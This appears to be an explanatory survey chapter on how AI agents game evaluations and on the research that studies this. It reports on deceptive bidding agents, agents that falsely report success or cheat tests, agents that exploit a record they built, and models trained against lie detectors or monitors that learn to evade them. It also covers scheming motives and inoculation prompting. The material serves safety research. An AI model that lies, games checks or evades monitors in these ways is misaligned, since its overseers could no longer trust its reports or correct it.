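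Most of the benefit therefore comes from accounting for manipulation at all, and deliberate underweighting adds a little more. Underweighting is also hard to sustain, because once people game less, the score becomes more informative and the data then seem to justify a weight of 0.74. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underused credit scores would be at a disadvantage to its competitors. A company that promoted agents more cautiously than its rivals might face the same pressure.

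The result also assumes that gaming is pure waste. But preparing for a test can teach something, and *Stakes and Signals* describes a case in which higher stakes made test scores more informative. Similar students in Brazil took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes assessment of their school or as a high-stakes entrance exam for leading universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as it would be if wealthier students prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university, possibly because some students don't try hard on a test that doesn't matter to them. If that was the cause, the benefit may not carry over to agents, which will attempt a task without the prospect of promotion.

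*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) finds that making a metric harder to game always reduces gaming when evaluations allocate a fixed number of places by rank, as the company's thirty promotions do. It can increase gaming when the score sets a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan. If most of the variation in a score comes from gaming, employers trust it little and gaming earns little. Making the score somewhat harder to game can then raise employers' trust faster than it reduces the opportunity to game, so gaming increases. A system that gives an agent more freedom each time its reputation rises works more like a price than like a fixed set of places.

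### Bidders that learn to win on claims

These models describe people or unspecified agents. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) tested language models in a setting where only claims affected the outcome. In each of 50 scenarios, a client describes a job and two agents bid for it. Each bidder has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The client sees only what the bidders claim and chooses one. An auditor that can see the private profiles then identifies false claims, but it does not affect the outcome.

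After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Its underlying model and private profile stayed the same, so the new instructions could not make it better at the job. The table shows results for agents that the experimenters had neither permitted nor forbidden to deceive. The deception rate is the share of sessions with at least one falsehood.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Deception rate before | Deception rate after |
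|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

The experiment by Ying and colleagues cannot support their conclusion that competition makes deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". Such a strategy persists when others compete against it over many rounds, but each agent in the experiment revised its strategy only once.

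Deception rates also had little room to rise, since every model started above 80%. On average they rose from 88% to 94%, while win rates rose from about 6% to 37%. The share of conversational turns containing a falsehood rose more, from 48% to 63%, but even that does not obviously explain a sixfold increase in wins. The agents may also have learned to answer the client's stated needs more directly or to present their bids better.

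Runs in which the experimenters told agents to prefer truthful strategies support the same conclusion. Some of these agents won very often, and Gemini won every time, but they were not reliably honest. With this guidance, Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance, although the claims appeared in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. This weakens the comparison between the strategies labeled honest and deceptive.

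GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor. Ying and colleagues report that its judgements agreed closely with human annotators', but its errors could still affect both the win rates and the deception rates. The client could not check claims, and a bidder that won by exaggerating never had to deliver. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the arena leaves out long-term reputation. The study is good evidence that agents get better at winning on claims when claims are all that a client sees. It does not show how agents would behave if some clients asked for proof or remembered which bidders had let them down.

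### Apparent success on work that is hard to judge

In the spring of 2026, some researchers who run AI agents for long stretches reported seeing agents in ordinary work oversell their results, play down problems, and stop early while announcing that they had finished. These habits were most common on large tasks that no program could easily check. A second copy of the model, acting as reviewer, caught many of the faults but sometimes accepted a misleading write-up. Some runs that cheated achieved less than honest runs but looked better to the reviewer.

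These researchers call the pattern apparent-success-seeking. They think that when work is hard to grade, training rewards whatever impresses the grader, so models acquire a loose collection of impressive-looking habits rather than a secret plan. This is the multitask problem again, since appearance is measured and substance is not. They expect the easily noticed forms to fade as companies respond to annoyed customers, and the habits to last longest on questions where experts disagree.

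Other researchers, some of them at AI companies, accept much of the description but find it less alarming. They say current models do not strategically cover up mistakes and generally admit them when asked. They also note that an older fear, that models would knowingly play along with their training to protect other goals, has so far not come true in the training of commercial models. Several argue that an agent that abandons a large task may have lost track of it, which is a lack of ability rather than a preference for looking good. Others observe that work nobody can judge today may be easy to judge in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed.

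The evidence for the pattern is mostly personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced, on tasks longer and harder than most people assign. That may be why it makes the problem look much worse than Zhang's study of coding sessions, which found severe misrepresentation in only around 2% of them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results that also suggest difficulty matters. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, because an agent can only admit failure or fake success.

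Bowkis and colleagues, of the British government's AI Security Institute, write about agents that do AI safety research. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, people's judgement is systematically wrong. Scientists, for example, have often backed mistaken theories for decades. They argue that deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's future behaviour is a task of the second kind.

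Their central argument is that when people optimise agents for reviewers' approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that reviewers miss. This does not require agents to sabotage anything. Suppose an agent's reports contain ten errors each, reviewers can recognise five of them, and optimisation removes nine-tenths of the recognisable errors and none of the rest. The reports now contain 5.5 errors on average, a reduction of almost half. But reviewers find only 0.5 errors per report instead of 5, which looks like a tenfold improvement, and they cannot recognise 91% of the errors that remain.

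This example assumes that optimisation doesn't change the number of unseen errors. They could become rarer if care with visible errors made the agent more careful elsewhere, or more common if the agent took effort from unseen work, as in the multitask model. A falling count of detected errors overstates progress unless unseen errors fall just as fast.

Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes unlike those people make, which reviewers would not think to look for. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. The researchers doubt that safety research can rely on this, because people might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system. An ordinary software company has less of this problem, since many hidden faults eventually crash a program or annoy a customer, though this may happen only after several monthly rankings.

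### Agents that build a good record and then exploit it

Neglect and overselling require no change in an agent's conduct over time, but a deliberate cheat can behave well until its record earns it influence and then exploit that influence. Human traders have long done this, and designers of online reputation systems have developed defences against it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts these defences to groups of language-model agents that answer the same question and combine their answers into one.

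A simple reputation system gives more weight to agents that did well in the past. Suppose three of ten agents have excellent records and a weight of 5, while the other seven have a weight of 2 each. If the three submit the same wrong answer, they outvote the seven 15 to 14.

MiniRep starts with the same historical weights but adjusts them for each agent's conduct on the current question before combining the answers. It estimates an answer's quality from its agreement with other answers and a small language model's assessment, and it also checks for signs of manipulation. MiniRep limits the total weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, so that many copies do not count as many independent opinions. After settling on an answer, it updates separate records of each agent's long-term quality, recent quality and any suspicious behaviour.

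Recent conduct should be judged separately from the long-term record, even when the checks catch every fault. If one of the company's coding agents completes 400 changes without a fault and then begins to spoil every second change, its lifetime average stays at 90% or better for another 100 changes, which is five weeks' work and includes 50 faulty changes. Its average over the latest twenty changes falls below 90% after about six. But the shorter record is also less fair to faithful agents. An agent that fails 5% of its changes through honest mistakes and false alarms has a 7.5% chance of falling below 90% in any given set of twenty. A rule that dropped every agent whose latest twenty changes fell below 90% would therefore remove about one such faithful agent in thirteen each week.

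Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on mathematics, programming and the classification of emotions, with 100 tasks in each area and up to three malicious agents out of ten. They compared it with seven other methods, including established reputation systems. When agents attacked, MiniRep answered 62.0% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. But its lead was almost as large without any attack, at 66.8% to 59.3%. Most of its advantage in mathematics therefore seems to come from judging answers better in general rather than from resisting attackers.

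The most relevant results concern malicious agents that first built a reputation and then exploited it. On the programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight such conditions, tied in two and lost in one. Its gains were only one to three tasks out of 100, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. The alternatives still solved 78% to 82% of the tasks under these attacks, so MiniRep had little damage to prevent. Without attacks, it did slightly worse on programming than a simple majority vote.

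MiniRep can judge current conduct partly because all ten agents answer the same question, so an odd answer stands out. The software company gives each change to a single agent, and would have to pay several agents per change to make the same comparison. Without that comparison, its evidence about an agent's current conduct comes from the same tests, grades and occasional readings as the agent's past record, so a fault they miss won't count against the agent in either.

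## What changes when agents are trained on the record

Unlike picking among agents, training on the record can turn an agent that would have failed a check into one that passes it. An example that AI safety researchers have debated since 2025 shows how much this difference can matter.

A developer has many ideas for training an agent, but only one in ten produces a faithful agent. The developer has a test that 90% of faithful agents pass and 90% of unfaithful agents fail. Out of 1,000 agents trained using these ideas, about 100 are faithful, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 unfaithful agents, 90 also pass. If the developer discards every agent that fails, half of the 180 that remain are faithful.

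Now suppose the developer makes the test part of training, penalizes agents for failing it, and continues until every agent passes. The example assumes the test is easy to get around, so a small adjustment would let any unfaithful agent that fails it pass while remaining unfaithful. Gradient descent will probably make that adjustment, because it reduces the penalty. All 1,000 agents then pass, but only 100 are faithful, the same 10% as without the test.

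Something similar happens with people. If you ask strangers to translate a sentence into French, most of those who succeed will speak French. But if you first publish the sentence and offer a large prize for translating it, anyone with a phone can look up the answer, so a correct translation no longer shows that someone speaks French.

The result depends on what training does to the 810 unfaithful agents that would have failed. The example assumes that they all learn to pass and none become faithful. If training made about 400 of them (49%) faithful, it would do as well as discarding the agents that fail. It would also cost less, because a developer who discards failures must train between five and six agents for each one that passes.

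Discarding also works less well when faithful agents are rarer and the test is weaker. If 1% of agents are faithful and they are only twice as likely to pass, discarding failures raises their share to about 2%. With pass rates of 80% and 40%, training would reach the same share by making fewer than 2% of the failing agents faithful, though a developer would hardly want to rely on either method.

The ideas on the list may also succeed or fail together, since the same people usually came up with them. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first agent passes the test, the chance that it is faithful is 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure is evidence that the whole list is bad. If the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. A developer who kept trying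 ideas until an agent passed would end up with a faithful one 10% of the time, no better than by training on the test. The number of agents discarded is therefore part of the evidence about the one that passed.

Another objection is that the test influences all training anyway, because developers already reward answers that seem honest and helpful, and those rewards overlap with any test of honesty. Some researchers add that a signal may do the most good early in training, when a model is too weak to fake the desired behaviour. Using it then would make the test less informative later but could produce a larger share of faithful agents. If that share rose from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than if it had only discarded agents, even if the test had become useless.

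### Motives that fit a flawed reward

Reinforcement strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. In late 2025, AI safety researchers set out this reasoning as the behavioural selection model. In this model, many patterns of computation, each active in some situations, produce an agent's decisions. A pattern's influence is how much the agent's behaviour would change without it. When an action earns a high reward, training increases the influence of the patterns that led to it. Predicting which patterns will be influential after training therefore requires working out what each would make the agent do during training and how much reward that would earn.

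In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result. The word describes how the agent behaves and does not imply that the agent has feelings or a coherent plan.

Suppose the software company trains a coding agent on a reward that adds the number of tests it passes to the grading model's score. A few of the tests wrongly reject good code, so an agent can earn more by *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed. The table compares four motives.

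| Motive | What it aims at | When a test rejects good code | Likely conduct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward itself, or staying in use | Gives the test what it accepts | Continues to follow whatever earns reward |
| Scheming | A long-term goal, such as power | Gives the test what it accepts | Pursues the goal when an opportunity comes |
| Mixture of narrow motives | Passing tests, pleasing the grader and so on | Gives the test what it accepts | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble training |
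| Intended | What the company wants | Submits the good code and loses reward | Continues to do what the company wants |

The first three can earn the highest possible reward, and the company could not tell them apart by their scores. The intended motive earns slightly less because the reward is flawed. A fitness-seeker is probably easier to expose than a schemer, because it will tend to accept an honest offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A schemer has a reason to refuse, since it could lose its place in the fleet by accepting.

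Training does not always find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If an agent would try a certain hack once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that it tries the hack at all in 1,000 attempts is below 10%, and training cannot reinforce a behaviour that never occurs. Many current models probably finish training without trying every hack that would have earned more reward. A penalty early in training may also discourage an agent from trying a kind of hack before it discovers a version that the checks don't detect.

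The model therefore combines reward with priors, meaning all the other factors that make some motives more likely than others. Habits an agent learned from its initial training text can survive later training. Simple motives that apply everywhere may be easier to learn than a mix of narrow ones, though narrow motives need less reasoning in each case. Under the model, scheming may also be more likely because a great many long-term goals would give an agent a reason to earn reward. A critic replied that counting goals proves little without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn.

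Another critic doubted that the three categories are the ones that matter, since an agent in any of them could behave well or badly after training. The critic argued that a principal needs an agent that behaves the same way during training and afterward. The authors agreed in part but considered schemers far more dangerous than fitness-seekers, whose aims are usually more limited.

In a later clarification, the authors wrote that they should have stressed a larger omission, which a critic had also raised. The model leaves out the possibility that an agent may think about its own goals and revise them, which could be the main source of its motives. Goals might also spread between agents through shared memory or communication while they are in use. Researchers can use the model to identify motives that a flawed reward fails to remove, but not to predict which of them an agent will end up with.

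### One update changes every copy

Most of the company's 300 agents run on the same model, so they share its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the company trains that model on the work of its top thirty agents, it changes every agent that runs on the model, including those whose work wasn't used. In the earlier three-type example, concealed cheats needed fifty rounds of picking to reach 40% of the fleet, but training could give a concealed habit to all the agents that share the model in one update.

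Picking could not easily remove the habit afterwards, because picking works only when agents differ, and they would all have the habit. But a successful correction would spread just as quickly. The company could also keep the shared weights fixed and train a small add-on for a single agent, which would confine any benefit or damage to that agent and its copies.

### Lie detectors that produced honesty or evasion

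*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether training on a check makes models behave better or merely pass it. Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance director asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the background facts.

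Cundy and Gleave imitated a developer with two kinds of reviewers. Expensive reviewers recognise lies, while cheap ones prefer the deceptive answer unless something alerts them to the lie. Cundy and Gleave used accurate labels on 5% of the conversations to train a lie detector, which reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The detector then helped to label the remaining conversations. Simulated reviewers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1, and a detected lie at −1. They chose between the two answers according to these values, with some randomness, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

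Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these choices with two common methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, a second model trained on the reviewers' choices scores them, and training reinforces the higher-scoring ones. In DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers and doesn't write its own. The table shows three of the resulting models, all based on Llama-3.1-8B.

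| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of the trained models' answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy.

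A model that always lied, regardless of the detector, would earn a reward of 2 for each lie that got through and lose 1 for each that was caught. Telling the truth always earns 1, so constant lying earns more only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. The GRPO models became liars at much higher catch rates, so they must have learned to tell the lies that the detector missed, and Cundy and Gleave found that their answers nearly always got past the detector used in training. DPO gave models much less opportunity to learn which lies would get through, because it gave them no feedback on their own attempts.

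Lowering the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm lets it catch more lies but also causes more false alarms. It caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged one truthful answer in 1,000, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged one in 100. GRPO training yields mostly deceptive models at the first setting and mostly honest models at the second. A company that set the threshold high to reduce its reviewers' workload could therefore end up training its agents to evade the detector.

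The third factor was KL regularization, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, in this case an honest one. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

In every version of the experiment, undetected lies earned the highest reward. Some models stayed honest because training did not find those lies or because the penalty kept it from reaching them. Better optimisation could therefore make these models deceptive. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a more accurate scoring model, it generally produced more deception at the same detector accuracy.

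They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, strong regularization, training methods with little exploration, and a second monitor for checking whether the model has adapted to the first detector. The advice on regularization will be hard to follow at the largest scale, since developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak regularization. Detectors are more accurate on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. The three sizes tested, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, showed no clear trend.

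The study used one dataset, simulated reviewers, and models that their developer had already trained to be honest, so the exact tipping point will probably differ in other settings. But it does show that the same kind of pressure, applied with the same kind of detector, can make a model either honest or evasive.

### The same reading from opposite outcomes

A developer who trains on a monitor needs to know whether the agent became faithful or only appears faithful. Zhou and Tao (2026) found in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that the monitor's readings may not show which happened. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems and rewarded it for passing one visible test. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed that test but failed any of the hidden ones.

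Their main monitor estimates how early in its written reasoning a model settles on its final answer, because the most common hack in this setting is available immediately. One version measures this at five points in the reasoning and another at a single point. Early commitment reduced the reward. They trained three models with each version, changing only the random seed between runs. The table shows 128 solutions from the end of each run.

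| Version of the monitor | Run | Hacks | Passed all tests | Median monitor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 1 | 15.6% | 42.2% | 0 |
| Five points | 2 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Five points | 3 | 88.3% | 3.1% | 0 |
| One point | 1 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 0 |
| One point | 2 | 13.3% | 30.5% | 0 |
| One point | 3 | 9.4% | 34.4% | 0 |

Without a monitor, a model hacked in 98% of its solutions. By comparison, three of the six monitored runs ended much better and three ended almost as badly. The median score was zero in all six, and the average was no more useful. With the single-point version, the run that hacked 93% of the time averaged 0.020, while the two better runs averaged 0.127 and 0.154, so a company that picked the model with the lowest average would have picked the worst one.

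The monitor had looked reasonable before training. Given one hack and one honest solution from an earlier model, both versions would rate the hack as more suspicious about three times in four. A third monitor, which read the model's activations, did slightly better on this test but failed completely during training. The training setup took its score at a different place in the output from where Zhou and Tao had validated it, so the score was near zero from the first recorded step. All three models trained with this monitor hacked at least 95% of the time.

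Zhou and Tao point out that their method made a low score easy to reach, because it penalised a solution only for committing earlier than other solutions to the same problem. They also used very weak regularization, a setting in which earlier work had often found evasion. Three runs for each monitor are too few to estimate how often training goes wrong, and even the better models hacked in 9% to 16% of their solutions. But one good and one bad run with the same reading would be enough to support the conclusion. They found three of each, and in this experiment only the hidden tests distinguished the good runs from the bad ones.

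### The dispute over training against monitors

Concern about such training grew after Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising suspicious reasoning could suppress the visible evidence of reward hacking faster than the hacking itself. Some researchers concluded that developers should never train on a monitor of a model's reasoning or activations. Others think this goes too far.

Supporters of wider use start from the fact that developers already train on imperfect signals, such as ratings of how good an answer seems. They believe this has made current assistants mostly helpful and honest, although they concede that agents still hack rewards and do careless work on long tasks. Nobody yet understands a model's internals well enough to write the desired goals into them directly instead. If every usable signal is imperfect, developers have to choose which ones to train on, because refusing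 them all would leave them without a practical way to shape an agent's behavior.

Supporters don't recommend simply penalising everything a monitor flags. A developer could instead repair the faulty test that made a hack possible or leave the flagged work out of the training data. The developer could also have a model describe the fault in general terms and then train the agent on a written principle that covers the whole class of faults, including versions the monitor would miss. In the opening example, measures like these would increase the share of failing agents that become faithful. Training on several strong and different monitors at once might do the same, if behaving well is easier than getting past all of them.

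It may also matter whether a signal conflicts with the rest of the reward. If an agent gains reward by hacking and loses it by mentioning the hack in its reasoning, it gets the most reward by hacking without mentioning it. Rewarding readable reasoning creates no such conflict, so it is probably less risky.

Opponents reply that when a monitor stops flagging a fault after training, the obvious explanation is that the fault is still there and the monitor no longer detects it. They think anyone who trains on a monitor should have to show otherwise. They are most protective of models' written reasoning. Current models seem unable to plan at length without it, so it is some of the best available evidence of scheming. Developers who train on it to remove everyday annoyances could lose that evidence when they need it most. Supporters share some of this worry, and would rather withdraw an agent caught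 scheming than try to train the scheming out of it. A few opponents also reject training on ordinary ratings of answers, for the same reason.

The experiments partly support both sides. Cundy and Gleave's honest models show that evasion is not inevitable, even when the reward favours it. Zhou and Tao's six runs show that a developer can't rely on the monitor used in training to confirm that a model hasn't learned to evade. Most people on both sides want to keep at least some tests out of training, though they disagree about how many and how different those tests must be.

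### Asking for the fault during training

Developers can also keep a flawed reward and change the training prompts instead. Suppose a company trains an agent on solutions that pass a test by cheating. If the prompts ask for ordinary working code, the agent learns to respond to such requests by cheating. *Inoculation prompting* adds an explicit request to cheat to each training prompt. The agent then learns to cheat on request, and the company leaves out the request when it deploys the agent.

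Under the behavioural selection model, this might help because the added request lets an agent that simply follows instructions earn the full reward too. Training would then be less likely to favour an unintended motive over the intended one.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of fault. In the programming test, they trained a small model entirely on solutions that passed the visible test by cheating. When the training prompts included the added request, the model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions with normal prompts. With two of the four wordings, it also solved more problems than it had before training, probably because the cheating solutions still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. Adding an unrelated instruction, such as to avoid a certain programming language,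 worked much worse.

The other three tests covered a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and abusive replies on Reddit. The method reduced the fault in each, but its effect depended on the wording of the instruction. In the mathematics test, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way.

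*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast between training and use. Two models cheated almost every time when the added text was present and almost never after the experimenters removed it.

The method is hard to apply to faults that nobody has noticed, because a developer has to know about a fault to ask for it. A general request to do whatever passes the test might cover some of them. Wichers and colleagues found that requests tended to work better if they already brought out the fault before training, but models often refuse to misbehave. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many of its requests failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the models refused. It also describes testing ten rewordings of one request to find a more effective version.

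Wichers and colleagues tested the method only on models trained to imitate fixed examples. Researchers have since used it in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes a prompt stating that hacks will help the developers find weaknesses in their training tasks and that "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

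*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation as cutting the link between the flawed part of the reward and a model's ordinary behaviour. The paper's own method keeps a link by labelling the training prompts according to how the developers evaluate the answers. The model can then learn how good behaviour depends on the evaluation, which may let developers ask for the behaviour that a stricter evaluation would reward. So far, only two small experiments support the idea.

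The most serious doubt about inoculation is whether it removes a fault or only hides it. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on code with security flaws. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly in conversations unrelated to code. Inoculated models behaved well by default, but telling them that they were evil brought out the bad behaviour relatively easily. Telling them that they wrote insecure code also brought it out to some degree.

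In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that even harmless instructions, including some with the opposite meaning, could have this effect if they resembled the inoculation prompt in form. Training on good examples had a similar weakness. GPT-4o trained on 20% flawed code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. The figure was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the coding examples. In another experiment, the fault remained after the model had trained on 10,000 good conversations.

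These experiments were small and artificial, but Dubiński and colleagues still consider such methods useful because they often remove the fault from ordinary conversations and make it less frequent elsewhere. Inoculation removed more of the fault when the model trained on its own outputs or when the training examples included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to how companies train their most capable models, but neither eliminated the fault.

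## Diverse checks

A company whose checks miss some faults can add checks of a different kind. The software company's test suite runs a payments routine on a fixed list of cases. A second model could read the code, a program could run last month's real payments through the new routine and compare the totals, and the finance department could report any accounts that no longer balance. An agent that wrote a correct routine passes all of these without extra work, while one that fixed only the tested cases has to get past each check separately. With enough checks, doing the job properly may take less effort than getting past them all.

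This reply assumes that the checks fail under different conditions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which such techniques can fail. They point out that several layers of protection are no better than one if they all fail under the same conditions.

### What four checks miss together

Suppose the company has four checks that each miss 30% of faults. If the checks are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, all four will miss about 0.8% of faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081).

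Now suppose that 10% of faults lie in a shared blind spot, meaning that all four checks always miss them. Each check still misses 30% of the other faults, independently of the rest. Together they miss

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081 = 0.107

or 10.7% of faults, about thirteen times as many as before. Each check alone now misses 37% of faults, but that accounts for little of the increase. If each check's overall miss rate stays at 30%, including the blind spot, the four still miss 10.2% together. A company that measured each check separately would get 30% every time and could not tell whether its checks jointly missed 0.8% of faults or 10.2%.

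Adding more checks with the same blind spot hardly helps. A fifth lowers the joint miss rate from 10.7% to 10.2%, and no number of them can bring it below 10%. A fifth check that instead catches 70% of faults both inside and outside the blind spot lowers the rate to 3.2%.

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If each of four checks wrongly flags 5% of faithful work, independently, and one flag is enough to reject a change, the company rejects 18.5% of faithful work. It could require two flags instead, but it would then miss more faults.

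| Rule for rejecting work | Faults missed, independent checks | Faults missed, 10% in a blind spot | Faithful work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, one flag | 30% | 37% | 5% |
| Four checks, any flag | 0.8% | 10.7% | 18.5% |
| Four checks, at least two flags | 8.4% | 17.5% | 1.4% |

False alarms can undo the benefit of extra checks when the company picks agents by their results. In the earlier example, 95% of faithful agents and 99% of concealed cheats passed each round. If each round has four such checks and the company rejects an agent after any flag, 81.5% of faithful agents and 96.1% of concealed cheats pass. The ratio of the cheats' pass rate to the faithful agents' rises from 1.04 to 1.18, so one round now shifts the odds toward concealed cheats as much as four rounds did before. For both groups to pass at the same rate, one of the four checks would have to catch concealed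 cheats in about 16% of rounds instead of 1%. Adding a check that is no better at catching concealed cheats can therefore make the fleet worse, unless the company rechecks flagged work before counting it against an agent.

### Faults that survive selection

Selecting agents also changes which faults remain. Suppose 1,000 agents in a large fleet each repeat one fault, and 100 of those faults lie in the blind spot. The company drops every agent that any of the four checks flags. About 107 of the faulty agents remain, including all 100 whose faults lie in the blind spot. The share of faults that the checks miss therefore rises from 10.7% in this round to 93% in the next.

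The company might not notice the change. If its engineers test the checks by planting a standard set of faults in sample work, they will find a miss rate of 10.7% both before and after selection, because selection doesn't affect the planted faults. New agents would dilute the effect. If new agents supplied half of the faults in the next round, in the original mix, the checks would miss 52% of all faults in that round.

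Training can produce a similar shift inside a single model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge determined the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that question. At regular intervals, the researchers asked three stronger models whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had newly credited.

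With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine at the first interval and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of subject and judge only once, so some of the difference could be chance. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a good enough judge can prevent the drift, at least over a training run of this length. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, which is what we would expect if their blind spots overlapped.

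### Combining checks in training

Researchers first combined checks in training by using several reward models, which learn from people's choices to score a model's answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes experiments that used another model's scores in place of true quality. Optimising hard against a single reward model eventually lowers true quality even as the score keeps rising. When the experimenters generated many answers and picked the one with the best combined score, cautious ways of combining scores, such as taking the lowest, prevented this decline. Simple averaging failed to prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline but needed weak KL regularisation to prevent it completely.

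Several reward models were thus enough for picking answers but not for reinforcing them. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers gave about the same benefit as three separate models. The three output layers share nearly all of one network, so the separate models may not have been very independent either.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) asked which properties of a monitor matter once a model trains against it. They built three training tasks with flawed rewards and trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on each, usually ten times with different random seeds.

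- In the coding task, a flaw in the evaluation let the model earn full reward without solving the problem.
- In the medical task, the model earned half the reward for a wrong answer if it agreed with a wrong diagnosis that the patient had suggested.
- In the biography task, the reward gave double weight to detail, so the model could gain by inventing facts.

Most of the experiments used the coding task. One monitor was a probe, which reads the model's activations, and the other was a larger language model acting as judge. Each penalized the answers it flagged. Most runs ended in reward hacking anyway, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than models trained without the flaw.

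Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or beat the real monitors, even those that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern, so a model cannot learn which hacks will get through.

A successful hack earned 3.5, and a flag subtracted 3. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks at random, a hack earns 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25, even though many attempts fail and the monitor wrongly flags some. If the monitor instead always misses one recognisable tenth of hacks, a hack of that kind earns the full 3.5 every time. Even when the misses are random, hacking earns more than honest work if the monitor is less than about 82% accurate, assuming the same success rate for honest attempts.

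This result is only indirect support for diverse checks. The experiment used one monitor at a time, and no real monitor makes purely random errors. Several checks with different weaknesses might together come closer to random error, because a model would have to find the faults that they all miss. How rare those faults are depends on how similar the checks are, and the results of another experiment are discouraging on this point for AI judges.

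In three of the coding runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues gave the same work to three judges from other developers that had played no part in the training, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30%, 33% and 34%. Most of what the model had learned from one judge therefore carried over to the others. With only three runs, these drops are very uncertain, and plausible values range from roughly 12% to 51%. All four judges used the same instructions, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might have been more accurate.

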